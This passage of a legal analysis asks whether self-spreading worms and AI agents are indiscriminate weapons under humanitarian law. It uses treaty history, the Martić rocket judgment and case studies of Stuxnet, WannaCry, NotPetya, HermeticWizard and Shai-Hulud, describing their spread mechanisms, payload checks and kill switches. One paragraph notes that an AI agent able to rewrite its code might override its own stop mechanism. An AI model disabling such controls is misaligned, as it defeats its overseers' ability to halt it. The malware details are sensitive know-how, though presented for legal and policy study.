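A year after the amendment, many governments agreed to ban anti-personnel mines entirely, including those that destroy themselves. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 prohibits using, making, stockpiling and transferring them. The United States had asked for an exception for self-destructing mines in its anti-tank systems, and it did not join the treaty after the other negotiators refused. According to the preamble, as reproduced in the National Academies' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*, anti-personnel mines were killing or maiming hundreds of people every week, "mostly innocent and defenceless civilians", and had severe consequences for years after soldiers laid them. The preamble also invokes the principle of distinction, but the treaty does not declare that mines were already unlawful under that principle.

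A total ban on mines is easier to check than a rule about timers, because an inspector who finds a mine need not work out whether its timer functions. The reverse is partly true of malware, because analysts who capture a copy can often find an expiry date in the code, while a stockpile of unreleased malware is almost impossible to inspect.

In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland cited the threat from Russia and gave notice that they were leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. A state that leaves a treaty is still bound by the customary rule against indiscriminate weapons, and this would apply to worms if they fall under that rule.

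### The Orkan rockets in Zagreb

A court came closest to condemning a weapon under general law in *Prosecutor v Milan Martić* (2007), a judgment of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). On 1 May 1995, Croatia launched an offensive against Serb-held Western Slavonia. Milan Martić, president of the self-declared Serb republic in Croatia, responded by ordering rocket fire on Zagreb. According to the judgment, M-87 Orkan rockets struck without warning on 2 May, hitting streets in the city centre, a school and a village beside the airport. The next day, more rockets hit the national theatre and a children's hospital. The two attacks killed seven people and injured 214.

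The Orkan rockets fired at Zagreb were unguided and carried cluster warheads. Each warhead contained up to 288 bomblets, and each bomblet held 420 steel pellets that could kill at ten metres. The bomblets from one rocket spread over about two hectares. A rocket fired from the maximum range of 50 kilometres could also miss by about a kilometre in any direction, and the crews fired from between 47 and 51 kilometres away. A Serb army report listed the defence ministry, the presidential palace and the airport as targets. The airport was the only one of these targets that the rockets hit, and one bomblet landed in a car park there.

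The judges called the Orkan "an indiscriminate weapon" and treated the presence of military targets in Zagreb as irrelevant. They based this description on both the rocket's characteristics and "the firing range in this specific instance", so it was not a judgment on the weapon alone. They also noted that armies use the Orkan mainly against soldiers and armoured vehicles. On appeal, the ICTY (2008) said the trial judges had found that Martić's forces *used* the Orkan as an indiscriminate weapon, and upheld that finding "in the circumstances of the case".

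The charges also limit what can be concluded from the judgment. Maya Brehm, in the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *Weapons and the International Rule of Law* (2017), explains that the tribunal's statute did not list the use of an indiscriminate weapon as a crime but did give the court jurisdiction over attacks on civilians. The judges therefore used the nature of the Orkan as evidence that Martić had wilfully attacked Zagreb's population, and did not have to decide whether an army could ever use the rocket lawfully. The ICRC's *Rule 61 Decision*, a casebook page on the trial, still lists, as a question for students, whether the Orkan is inherently indiscriminate. The better reading is that the court condemned firing this rocket into a city from the limit of its range.

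Brehm finds the judges' use of numbers unclear. Experts had told the court that the Orkan was suitable for targets of at least 300 by 200 metres. The defence ministry compound measured 300 by 400, and the judges did not explain why meeting the minimum made no difference. One reason is how widely the rockets could scatter. On the expert evidence the appeal judges accepted, rockets fired from 49 kilometres could land anywhere in an area of about three square kilometres, and the compound would fill roughly 4 per cent of it. Rockets cluster towards the middle, so the chance of a hit was higher than 4 per cent, but most would still have landed outside the compound.

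In a later case, against the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, the tribunal's trial judges found that unguided rockets, as used against the town of Knin from 18 to 20 kilometres away, were not inherently indiscriminate. They also treated shells that landed within 200 metres of a military target as aimed at it, but the appeal judges rejected that standard. The tribunal thus left no accepted figure for how widely a weapon may scatter in a town. Lawyers have no agreed measure of scatter for a worm either, and physical distance is of little use because a hospital's computer may be one connection away from an army's.

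Two other points in the Martić judgments apply more easily to software. The trial judges held that by the second day, after extensive press coverage, everyone involved knew beyond doubt what the rockets did to a city. A state that has seen its worm escape once would have similar knowledge if it released the worm again. The appeal judges considered it irrelevant whether Martić's forces had another rocket system available, which supports the view that the lack of a better-controlled weapon is no excuse.

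When the tribunal reviewed the indictment in 1996, it observed that no formal provision prohibited cluster bombs. In 2008, states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans the type of warhead that hit Zagreb. The convention exempts munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target, and can both destroy and deactivate itself electronically. A timer alone is not enough. The closest software equivalent would be a worm that makes few copies, checks its target and then expires.

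### Why states preferred treaties

States usually dealt with lost control by writing a treaty on the particular weapon. The general rule rarely did the work alone.

| Weapon | What its user could not control | Main legal response | Did automatic neutralisation make it acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting naval mines | Where they went | Treaty of 1907 | Yes, if they became harmless within an hour |
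| V-weapons and balloon bombs | Where they landed | No specific treaty | The question never arose |
| Biological weapons | How far they spread | Treaties of 1925 and 1972 | No |
| Anti-personnel mines | When they exploded, and who set them off | Restrictions in 1996, ban in 1997 | Yes in 1996, no in 1997 |
| Orkan rockets with cluster warheads | Where they landed | Conviction in 2007, treaty in 2008 | Only under the treaty, and only with other safeguards |

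Governments may have adopted treaties on specific weapons because some doubt that the general rule against indiscriminate weapons outlaws any weapon by itself. But treaties can also ban stockpiles, require clearance and limit failure rates, which the general rule cannot do, so a government might want one even for a weapon it already considered unlawful. The record therefore does not prove that worms are lawful weapons, but it contains few precedents for calling them unlawful by nature. The strongest, the Orkan judgment, depends on how far the launchers were from their target.

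The record gives more support to automatic neutralisation, at least for weapons that are dangerous because they drift or linger. This remedy suits software well because a stop condition takes almost no effort to add. However, the earlier rules were written for weapons that could not interfere with their own safety devices. A mine's timer may fail, but the mine cannot reset it. An agent that can rewrite its own code might override its stop mechanism unless its designers put the mechanism where the agent cannot change it.

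## Is computer code a weapon in law?

Rule 71, the customary ban on indiscriminate weapons, covers computer code only if code is a weapon. If it is not, a state cannot break the rule by releasing a worm, however far the worm spreads. Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I also covers methods of warfare, but it applies only to attacks. Neither rule would therefore cover a self-propagating agent that was not a weapon and whose effects on computers did not amount to an attack.

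The treaty uses the words "weapon", "means" and "method" without defining them, as Biller and Schmitt (2019) point out in *Classification of Cyber Capabilities and Operations as Weapons, Means, or Methods*. In 2011 the US Department of Defense reported that there was no international consensus on what a "cyber weapon" is. The department's *Cyber Operations* (2015), a chapter of its law of war manual, refers to "weapons that employ cyber capabilities" and states that the law on cyber operations is not well settled.

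### The Tallinn Manual's definition

The best-known definition comes from *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study of how international law applies to cyber operations. The manual states that it expresses only the opinions of the two groups of experts who wrote it. Under its Rule 103, means of cyber warfare are cyber weapons and their associated systems. A cyber weapon is a tool that is used, designed or intended to be used to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects, and the experts expressly included software. Methods of cyber warfare are the tactics, techniques and procedures the parties use to conduct hostilities.

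*Scenario 22*, a fictional case from CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, shows the difference between means and methods of warfare. A state uses a network of thousands of hijacked computers to flood an enemy's emergency services with internet traffic. The network is the means, and the flooding is the method.

Rule 103 depends on Rule 92, which defines a cyber attack as an offensive or defensive operation that can reasonably be expected to cause injury, death, damage or destruction. Software is a weapon only if it is for carrying out such an attack, so any disagreement about what counts as an attack is also a disagreement about what counts as a weapon.

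The rule is also very broad, because *use* alone can make something a weapon. An ordinary maintenance program becomes one when an intruder uses it to overheat a turbine, and no lawyer could have reviewed it as a weapon beforehand. Biller and Schmitt would require a harmful design. They would count a club carved for hitting people as a weapon, but not a rock that a soldier picks up in a fight. The choice between use and design matters for AI agents because many have no military purpose when their developers release them.

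Some governments use similar definitions. According to CCDCOE's *Means and methods of cyber warfare*, Austria stated in 2024 that means of warfare include software used, designed or intended for an attack, and that states must review such software. Australia's guide to legal reviews defines a weapon as a device, "whether tangible or intangible", for causing injury or damage in war. The US Air Force and the British defence ministry prefer the term "cyber capabilities" but have not explained why.

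### Boothby's chain of effects

In *Methods and Means of Cyber Warfare*, William Boothby (2013), a retired Royal Air Force officer, argues that pressing the "enter" key can amount to using a weapon because of the consequences. He reasons that gas and germs are weapons even though they do not strike their victims with force, so a tool's status depends on the injury or damage its user or designer intends.

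Boothby divides the consequences of a cyber attack into three orders. Malware aimed at a waterworks first alters data in the control computer. The second-order effect is that the computer stops running the plant properly. The third-order effect is harm to the people who drink the water, which may have been the attacker's purpose. Boothby regards the malware as used against everything affected in this chain, so code can be a weapon even though it causes harm indirectly.

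A stoppage counts as damage if the plant needs repairs before it can restart, but not if it is brief and merely irritates people. A program that could cause harm is not a weapon if its operator uses it only to gather information. Boothby applies the ordinary weapons rules to code that does qualify as a weapon, and suggests that worms that by nature spread their effects uncontrollably may breach the ban on indiscriminate attacks.

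This approach works well for a program with one function but is harder to apply to an AI agent that can copy or delete a file, depending on what it finds. If the operator intended only spying and the agent deleted files, the intention and the result would support different classifications. The operator's instructions and the tools given to the agent would then be the best evidence of what it was for.

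### The case that code is never a weapon

Jeffrey Biller, a US Air Force lawyer, and Michael Schmitt, who edited the Tallinn Manual, argue that code cannot be a weapon. They compared how accepted weapons do harm, from clubs and bullets to fire, electricity, radiation, gas and germs, to find a common feature. They ruled out the transfer of energy, because germs and some chemicals harm people without it, and immediate injury, because a weak radiological device may take years to make anyone ill.

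They settled on two features of a weapon. Its effect is to injure, kill, damage or destroy, and it causes that harm with no further device or action in between. They call this final harm the "terminal effect".

They argue that code lacks the second feature because it is only a set of instructions, and the harm comes from the machine that follows them. They compare code to a false message from an air traffic controller, who tells a pilot in bad weather that the plane is at 2,000 feet when it is at 500. The controller is responsible for the crash, but nobody would call the message a weapon. In another example, which is closer to sabotage by software, someone walks into a factory and tampers with the cooling system until the machinery overheats. In their view, the intruder has caused damage without using a weapon, and so has a hacker who does the same thing remotely.

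The biological comparison is a problem for this argument. Biller and Schmitt accept that germs are weapons and say that a virus harms the body without the body having to act. But Fidler, in *Cyber Capabilities Are Not Weapons of War?*, replies that smallpox does much of its damage by making the victim's immune system overreact. Nerve agents also work partly through the victim's body, by blocking an enzyme so that the victim's own nerve signals overstimulate the muscles. If these are weapons, the target's part in producing the harm cannot disqualify code.

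Fidler does not conclude from this that the law should treat code like germs, because cyber operations have not aroused the same horror. But this difference does not fix the problem with the directness test.

Lisa Cohen draws the line differently in Völkerrechtsblog's *Is ‘Cyberwar’ Fought with Weapons?* (2021). She treats software as a weapon if it is automated, can start the process that leads to harm without further human action, and is intended and able to cause more than inconvenience. Stuxnet meets this test. If a tool only gives access to a waterworks and a person then changes the settings by hand, the tool is part of a method of warfare. The 2015 operation against Ukraine's power grid would probably also be a method, since the intruders took control of the equipment in real time.

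A harmful self-propagating agent would be a weapon under Cohen's test, and a clearer case than most malware, because the software does what a human intruder would otherwise do. Biller and Schmitt might reply that an agent improvising its way through a network resembles a skilled intruder more than a missile. They observe that operators sometimes write code during an operation, which looks more like tactics than building a weapon. Cohen's test still seems better for this kind of software, because a state can build, test and store an agent before releasing it, as it can with a missile but not with an intruder's improvisation.

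### What changes if code is only a method

Apart from Rule 71, classifying code as a weapon mainly affects legal reviews and neutral countries. Biller and Schmitt stress that cyber operations amounting to attacks are subject to all the rules on targeting, including Article 51(4), even if the code is not a weapon. Attackers would also still have to choose the method likely to harm civilians least.

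Article 36 requires the parties to Additional Protocol I to review new methods as well as new weapons. The United States and other states outside the treaty may have no duty to review methods, and the Tallinn experts disagreed about whether customary law imposes one. Biller and Schmitt would have lawyers review categories of technique rather than every program. That would save time, because operators often alter their tools for each target. But a lawyer who approved self-replicating malware as a category would not learn that one worm had no off switch.

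The 1907 Hague Convention on neutrality in land warfare forbids warring states from moving munitions across neutral territory. It also allows neutral states to leave their telegraph and telephone cables open to both sides. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that sending malware through a neutral country's network breached the ban on moving munitions. Biller and Schmitt regard malware as a message, and the US manual takes the same approach. Cohen warns that calling code a weapon would make most cyber operations unlawful, since internet traffic nearly always crosses neutral networks. Cohen also warns that calling it a message could leave neutral countries with little protection. The comparison to a message fits worms poorly, because a worm installs copies of itself on the neutral computers it passes through.

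### How much harm makes an attack?

Governments disagree about whether stopping a computer without breaking it counts as an attack, which the treaty defines as an act of violence. In *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, Biggio and Kastelic (2026) compared national positions published by the end of 2025. Of the 24 states that mentioned the notion of attack, they class six as requiring something like physical damage and 12 as accepting a wider range of harm. The other six did not elaborate or wanted further study.

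Israel most clearly ties the definition of an attack to physical damage. Under its 2020 statement, reproduced in CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, a cyber operation that causes loss of function is not an attack unless the loss results from physical damage or is a step towards it. For example, shutting off the power at a military airfield could be an attack if the planners expect an aircraft to crash as a result. Denmark (2023) also requires injury, death or physical damage. The Czech Republic (2024), the United Kingdom (2021) and Australia (2020) compare the effects with those of conventional or kinetic attacks, without explicitly ruling out loss of function.

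Sources disagree on how to classify New Zealand's position. Under its 2020 statement, loss of function counts if it is "equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". Biggio and Kastelic read this as permanent loss and put New Zealand in the narrower group, but CCDCOE lists it among the states that do not require physical damage.

The Tallinn experts took a middle position. Most of them would count loss of function as damage if repair required replacing physical components, and CCDCOE's *Scenario 28* applies this view to a set of ruined consoles. The experts could not agree on a precise threshold for lesser failures.

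France (2019) considers a cyber operation an attack if the target can no longer provide its service, even temporarily, as long as the adversary has to act to restore it, for example by reinstalling a network. Ireland (2023), Slovenia and Colombia (both 2025) also count operations that cause a loss of function. Costa Rica (2023) counts any disabling of a computer or network, whether temporary or permanent. Austria (2024) says an operation designed to disable an enemy network may be an attack, and the ICRC also counts disabling a computer by cyber means.

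A few statements go further. Italy (2021) includes disruption to the functioning of critical infrastructure. Germany (2021) includes harmful effects on electronic systems or the information they hold. Pakistan (2023) would treat undermining the confidentiality of a critical civilian system as a cyberattack, and also lists spreading fear through disinformation. However, Germany and Costa Rica exclude merely breaking into a network and copying data, and France excludes flooding a propaganda website until it goes offline, which it compares to jamming a radio station.

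The United States has not chosen a threshold. In 2016 it listed factors to consider, including whether the effects are kinetic and how extensive they are. The article *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment* urges the United States to publish clear and current views.

Israel argues that states have never treated electronic warfare, economic sanctions or the seizure of property as attacks, even when they did great harm. Ireland appeals to the purpose of the law, arguing that if only physical damage counted, an army that set out to disable a civilian banking or electricity network might not have to follow the rules that protect civilians from attack. The treaty's wording gives Ireland some support, because it defines military objectives partly by the advantage gained from their "neutralization" as well as their destruction. But the definition also includes capture,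 which need not involve an attack, so neutralization may not either.

The wider view is more convincing for software, because disabling a system is often the only aim of a cyber operation. Of the 18 states that Biggio and Kastelic assign to a side, twice as many support this view as oppose it, but 18 states are too few to settle a customary rule.

Even the physical-damage view covers some disruptive worms, because planners must consider foreseeable indirect harm. If an agent shuts down a city's electricity and patients in intensive care are likely to die, the operation is an attack even if no equipment breaks. The views differ when the agent cuts power to an office district for six hours and engineers just switch it back on. France would probably call that an attack, but Israel would not.

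### When a worm deletes or encrypts files

States also disagree about whether data is an "object" in IHL. If it is, deleting a civilian's files destroys a civilian object. Biggio and Kastelic found that only 11 states had stated a position. Israel and Denmark say no, because objects are traditionally things that people can see and touch. Seven states say yes in some form, including France, Germany, Austria, Colombia and Costa Rica, and the other two want more study. The ICRC calls the question unresolved, but argues that excluding essential civilian data, such as medical and tax records, would leave an important gap in protection.

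Boothby takes a position between these two, treating data as an object only when it is critical to the operation of the targeted system. A worm that erased a refinery's control software would damage an object, but one that erased the staff's old correspondence would not. This test fits Boothby's focus on effects, though it gives little protection to a country's land registry, whose value lies in its records rather than its easily replaced computers.

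If a worm deletes a tax authority's records but leaves its computers running, Israel and Denmark consider this an attack only if it will foreseeably lead to injury or physical damage. For states that treat data as an object, the deletion itself can be an attack, and the worm would then be a weapon under Rule 103's approach. Biller and Schmitt call the question of data a "red herring" for deciding what is a weapon, because they think the target computer does the deleting whether or not data is an object.

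A worm may instead erase the files that a computer needs to start. The computer then stops working, so the legal result depends less on the status of data. In *The Regulation of Cyber Weapons*, Tsagourias and Biggio (2022) discuss Shamoon, a virus that deleted data from more than 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco. They conclude that it falls outside the Tallinn Manual's definition of a weapon, and propose a wider definition that includes tools for neutralising or incapacitating objects. They may overstate the gap, because by their own account the manual counts a loss of function as damage if someone has to reinstall the system. Shamoon could therefore qualify if the workstations needed reinstalling.

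Encrypted files still exist, so even if data is an object, it is debatable whether locking it destroys or damages it. The stronger argument for treating encryption as an attack is that it causes a loss of function. Costa Rica says that encrypting data with ransomware is an attack, even though the effect is temporary and reversible. A government that requires physical damage would normally disagree.

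Biggio and Kastelic consider a case in which a state releases file-wiping malware into the control system of a power grid. The grid supplies one data centre that runs military simulations and another that holds social security records. If planners expect the malware to cause fires, the operation is an attack on every view, but only those who treat data as an object must weigh the lost records as civilian harm. If planners expect it only to delete data, the operation is not an attack on the narrow view, and little applies beyond the duty of constant care. On the wide view it is still an attack, and an indiscriminate one if the malware spreads uncontrollably across civilian and military data.

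Treating data as an object also lets attackers lawfully target military files themselves. But an attacker who could gain a similar advantage by deleting the files may have to do so instead of destroying the building that holds them.

### Is the worm a weapon everywhere it lands?

A worm may pass through thousands of civilian computers before its payload finds a target. CCDCOE's *Scenario 10* describes malware that copies itself from computer to computer, searching for a controller that several armed forces use to maintain their equipment. When it finds one, it makes the maintenance machines damage the equipment they are servicing. On any other computer, it briefly slows the system, tries to spread and shuts itself down.

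The scenario's analysis treats the malware as a weapon because it can cause physical destruction. It is still a weapon on a dentist's computer, just as an unexploded shell is still a weapon in a field. But the malware does not attack every computer it reaches. If the slowdown is only an inconvenience, it does not amount to an attack and does not make the malware indiscriminate. Rule 105 of the Tallinn Manual leads to a similar result. If the spread itself would inevitably do enough harm to civilian computers to count as an attack, the malware is unlawful no matter how precise its payload is.

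This separation between carrier and payload makes sense, but the reviewer would need facts about both. A short delay that is trivial on an office computer may matter on a hospital monitor. The reviewer would also need to know how likely the malware is to reach a civilian workshop that uses the same controller, because the payload would run there too.

Tsagourias and Biggio doubt that the parts of malware can easily be separated, because the same underlying technology may let it spread, gain access and cause damage, and each step contributes to the final result. They would therefore judge the tool as a whole. The Tallinn definition allows the parts to be treated separately, because it describes a weapon as the "aspect of the system" that causes the harm. The payload would then be like a warhead and the carrier like the missile that delivers it. The Tallinn experts classed both weapons and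 weapon systems as means of warfare, so the carrier would still fall under Article 51(4), though perhaps not under Rule 71, which mentions only weapons.

An analyst who captures an AI agent before it reaches its target may find no clearly destructive payload, because the agent may work out the harmful step only when it arrives. Under Rule 103 the agent is still a weapon if its operator released it to cause damage, because intention is enough. The agent's carrier may also do more harm than a simple worm's. An agent that runs its AI model on infected machines would probably use much more of their computing power, and the slowdown might be more than an inconvenience.

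### Four tools compared

The table applies the competing views to four programs. Like the Tallinn Manual, it treats software for an attack as a weapon, although most governments have said only what they consider an attack. Israel and Denmark hold the physical-damage view. The Tallinn experts and Boothby also count some failures that need repair, and France and Costa Rica count loss of function and damage to data. In the last column, "method" means that Rule 71 does not apply but Article 51(4) still does if the operation is an attack.

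| Tool | Only physical harm counts | Failures needing repair also count | Loss of function and data count | Code is never a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that only spies | Not a weapon | Not a weapon | Not a weapon | Not a weapon |
| Worm that wipes files | Not a weapon, unless injury or physical damage is likely to follow | Weapon if the computers then need repair, or if injury or physical damage is likely to follow | Weapon | Method |
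| Agent that disables power controls | Weapon if injury or physical damage is likely to follow | Weapon if the controls need repair, or if injury or physical damage is likely to follow | Weapon | Method |
| Agent that only replicates | Not a weapon, unless the overload is likely to cause injury or physical damage | Not a weapon, unless the overload is likely to cause injury or damage, or failures that need repair | Not a weapon, unless the overload disables computers or is likely to cause other harm | Method at most |

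## How far did Stuxnet, WannaCry and NotPetya spread, and what did they damage?

Stuxnet infected about 100,000 computers and damaged equipment at one Iranian plant. NotPetya destroyed data wherever it ran, and one shipping company lost 49,000 laptops to it. Much of the difference arose because Stuxnet checked each machine before doing any damage, and NotPetya did not.

No court has ruled on whether the worms below were indiscriminate weapons, and some spread outside any armed conflict, where Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I does not apply. They are still the best evidence of how the article's requirements on aim and effects would apply to software, because analysts have studied their code and victims have counted at least some of the damage.

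### Stuxnet, discovered in 2010

No government has admitted releasing Stuxnet. According to independent reports cited by CyberScoop, the United States and Israel used it against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Analysts know of two main versions. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Fully Operational* (2026), the journalist Kim Zetter says the worm was first released three years before it was discovered.

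The plant's control network had no internet connection, so someone had to carry the worm in. Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano recount in *Limiting viral spread* (2021) that an insider took the first version into Natanz on a USB drive, and that the attackers later infected the computers of five outside contractors. From there the worm copied itself over local networks, on removable drives and inside the project files that engineers use to program Siemens controllers.

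Stuxnet's most important limit was on its payload. The worm checked for Siemens' Step 7 software, then for particular controllers, and then for frequency converters, which set the speed of a motor. According to Kaminska and colleagues, the converters had to be running between 807 and 1,210 hertz, the range Natanz was known to use. If any check failed, the payload did not run.

The limits on Stuxnet's spread were looser. The security company Symantec reported in a 2011 dossier that a copy on a USB drive deleted itself after infecting three computers, and that the worm would not install itself on a new machine after 24 June 2012. The code also contained an uninstall routine. Kaminska and colleagues think the attackers could probably have removed the worm from computers that were not their target, but they left it there.

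Stuxnet may have reached the rest of the world from contractors' offices, without ever leaving Natanz. This is simpler than the common explanation that a programming error let it escape from Natanz, which the industrial security analyst Langner (2013) calls a misconception. Each copy logged the machines it had passed through, so Symantec could trace 12,000 infections back to ten starting points in five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. Those infections covered 1,800 network domains, and Symantec concluded that the worm had travelled through the five organisations' partners.

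Kaminska and colleagues consider Stuxnet's wider spread very probably unintentional. The attackers could still have foreseen it, since contractors have other customers. Symantec thought they might have accepted infections elsewhere in order to reach a computer with no internet connection. The earliest known version could spread only through Siemens project files, so the attackers added the other routes later, and Langner found that they came to accept a risk of discovery.

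By 29 September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran, and had seen traffic from more than 155 countries. The real total was higher, because Symantec could count only machines that contacted the worm's control servers after 20 July. Zetter told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Stuxnet had spread to "millions" of machines, but also said that nobody knows the exact number. Symantec's figure is safer to cite, as a minimum.

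Stuxnet's damage is counted in centrifuges, separately from its spread. According to Zetter, the first version closed valves so that gas built up inside the centrifuges. The later version spun them at about 1,400 hertz for 15 minutes and, on another occasion, slowed them almost to a standstill. During the sabotage, the plant's engineers saw recordings of normal readings.

The usual estimate that Iran lost about 1,000 centrifuges to Stuxnet is based on inference. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) uses the quarterly reports of international nuclear inspectors. The plant had 8,692 centrifuges installed in November 2009, and by February 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 groups in one section. The worm's code also contained a frequency of 1,064 hertz, the nominal speed of this type of centrifuge, and a top frequency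 of 1,410 hertz, close to the most its rotor can withstand.

But these centrifuges broke often anyway. Albright and colleagues cite officials who put normal failures at up to a tenth a year, which would be nearly 870 for a plant of that size. It was unusual for so many to break within a few months. The three analysts could not rule out badly made parts as the cause, and could not confirm that Natanz used the converters the worm targeted. Iran's president admitted problems with "a limited number" of centrifuges, while the head of its atomic energy organisation said that staff had caught the virus before it did any harm. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose over the same winter. The Institute for Science and International Security (2011), where the three analysts worked, later stated without qualification that the malware had led to the destruction of about 1,000 centrifuges.

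Stuxnet seems to have done little harm outside Natanz. It reached the oil company Chevron, for example, but Kaminska and colleagues report no damage to its systems. Symantec uses "collateral damage" to mean the unwanted copies outside the target, rather than harm to the infected systems.

A security firm reported Stuxnet in June 2010, and in August and September Microsoft fixed two of the flaws the worm exploited. Symantec stopped seeing new infections from Iran in late August, but thought Iran had most likely blocked connections to the control servers. By then the attackers had probably finished their work, though the worm's expiry date was still almost two years away.

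### WannaCry, May 2017

WannaCry began to spread on 12 May 2017. That December the US and British governments blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility. US prosecutors later charged a North Korean programmer.

WannaCry spread across the open internet and within organisations' networks through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. It did not need anyone to open an attachment or click a link, and it did not check whose computer it had reached. Before doing anything else, each copy tried to contact an unregistered web address and shut down if it got an answer. Analysts disagree about why. The address may have been an off switch, or a crude way to detect that a researcher was running the worm in a test environment, where such requests often get an automatic reply.

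Estimates of WannaCry's spread range from 200,000 to more than 300,000 computers in about 150 countries. Figures based on contacts with its kill-switch web address include copies that shut down without locking any files, so infection counts overstate the damage, though by much less than for Stuxnet.

Britain's National Audit Office found that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. The NHS identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated a total of over 19,000. In five areas, patients had to travel further for emergency treatment. More than half of the disrupted trusts had no infected machine, so a count of infected computers would have missed the harm to their patients. Some of these trusts had shut down email and other systems as a precaution, and others had lost access to shared records or services.

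The outbreak slowed the same day because the British researcher Marcus Hutchins found and registered the web address in the code, at first without realising that this would stop the worm. New copies shut down if they could reach the address. Copies on networks that blocked it kept running, and files that were already locked stayed locked. The address worked as an off switch, although WannaCry's operators never used it.

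### NotPetya, June 2017

NotPetya appeared on 27 June 2017, the day before a Ukrainian national holiday. In February 2018 several governments, including those of Britain and the United States, attributed it to Russia, which denies responsibility. According to Kaminska and colleagues, Britain condemned the malware's "indiscriminate design" in its statement, and the White House called the attack reckless and indiscriminate.

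NotPetya's attackers took over the update server for M.E.Doc, the most popular accounting program in Ukraine, so customers installed the malicious code as an update. The worm then moved within each organisation over trusted internal networks rather than the internet. It exploited a flaw in Windows and also reused stolen logins. The stolen logins let it reach machines with every security update installed. It spread abroad through multinational companies whose Ukrainian offices were connected to the rest of their networks.

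NotPetya released its payload without checking what it had reached. The attackers had the information they needed to add such a check and select targets, because the malicious updates had also collected the official registration number of each organisation that used M.E.Doc. Kaminska and colleagues take the collection of these numbers as a sign that the attackers intended a wide spread and wanted to know whose systems they had reached.

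There is no reliable total for the number of machines NotPetya infected. Microsoft at first counted about 12,500 machines in Ukraine and found infections in 64 other countries. That count was far too low, since the shipping company Maersk alone reported losing 49,000 laptops and 3,500 servers. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but its encryption was irreversible, so paying could not have recovered the data.

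In Ukraine, NotPetya disrupted banks, ministries and hospitals. Abroad, it cost the drug maker Merck and the delivery company FedEx hundreds of millions of dollars each, and it also reached the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion, a figure that Tom Bossert, then President Trump's homeland security adviser, confirmed to the journalist Andy Greenberg. The estimate is rough, but Maersk, Merck and FedEx together reported losses of well over $1 billion, so the order of magnitude is plausible.

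NotPetya had no remote off switch. An infected computer restarted within about an hour and then no longer worked, so it could not keep spreading the malware, and the outbreak ended within days.

Russia had occupied Crimea since 2014 and fighting continued in eastern Ukraine, so IHL already applied to the conflict. Kaminska and colleagues accept that this armed conflict was the setting for NotPetya's release, but argue that IHL did not govern the release because its effects fell below the threshold of a "use of force". That threshold concerns whether a state may resort to force at all. The more important questions are whether Russia released NotPetya in connection with the conflict, as the Ukrainian point of entry suggests, and whether wiping computers is an attack, on which France and Israel would probably disagree.

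### HermeticWizard, February 2022

On 23 February 2022, a few hours before Russia's full-scale invasion, someone released data-wiping malware against organisations in Ukraine. The Slovak security company ESET (2022) found that a worm it named HermeticWizard had spread the wiper through at least one of their networks. In its March 2022 analysis, ESET could not link the attack to any known group.

The HermeticWizard worm contacted only machines with local network addresses. It could also search a wider block of neighbouring addresses, but the copies it planted on other machines did not repeat that search. One of its two ways of spreading was to guess passwords from a list so short that ESET thought it unlikely to work even on very poorly protected networks. The worm ran the wiper on any computer it reached, whatever the computer's purpose, and ESET believed that nobody could recover those machines.

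ESET saw the wiper on hundreds of systems in at least five organisations. That count includes systems where the attackers installed the wiper without using the worm, in one case from the server that managed the whole network. ESET saw no sign that the attackers had targeted other countries. It did not describe any off switch or expiry date, but a worm that wipes its host and contacts only local machines runs out of targets without either.

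The computers on a local network can be far apart, though, because "local" describes how the network is organised. NotPetya also moved through internal networks, but it went around the world because it had thousands of points of entry, some of them in multinational companies. ESET reported that HermeticWizard's users had broken into their chosen organisations well in advance, so they could have learned where each network ended. Their choice of networks probably limited the damage as much as the code did.

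### Shai-Hulud, since September 2025

Shai-Hulud spreads through npm, a public registry from which programmers download ready-made packages of JavaScript code. One popular package may end up in thousands of products. According to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the worm steals a developer's login details, inserts itself into other packages under that developer's name and publishes them. Anyone who installs one of these packages may pass the worm on.

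It is uncertain who wrote the Shai-Hulud worm. SecurityWeek's *Over 100 NPM, PyPI Packages Hit in New Shai-Hulud Supply Chain Attacks* attributes it to the criminal group TeamPCP. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, attributes the May 2026 waves to the same group. But the security firm Wiz, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), thought different people might have launched the second wave, in November 2025. TeamPCP has since published the source code, so any competent group can now make a version.

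The worm does not limit which developers it reaches, though an April 2026 variant shuts down on computers set to Russian, which looks like a way for criminals to avoid trouble at home. The November version erases the user's home folder if it cannot spread any further. A version released in May 2026 erases it if the victim takes the obvious defensive step of cancelling the stolen login, according to Palo Alto Networks Unit 42. The program that checks for this stops after 24 hours.

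Researchers' counts of infected packages differ. For the first wave, CISA gives more than 500, while SecurityWeek's *640 NPM Packages Infected in New 'Shai-Hulud' Supply Chain Attack* gives over 180. For the second wave, SecurityWeek gives about 640, while NCSC New Zealand's *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) gives "almost 500". Timing may explain part of the difference, because the numbers rose by the hour. On 19 May 2026 the worm published 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in about an hour, the fastest wave that Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 had recorded. None of these figures measures how many computers ran the malicious code. Most of the known harm is stolen passwords and keys, and there is no public count of erased folders.

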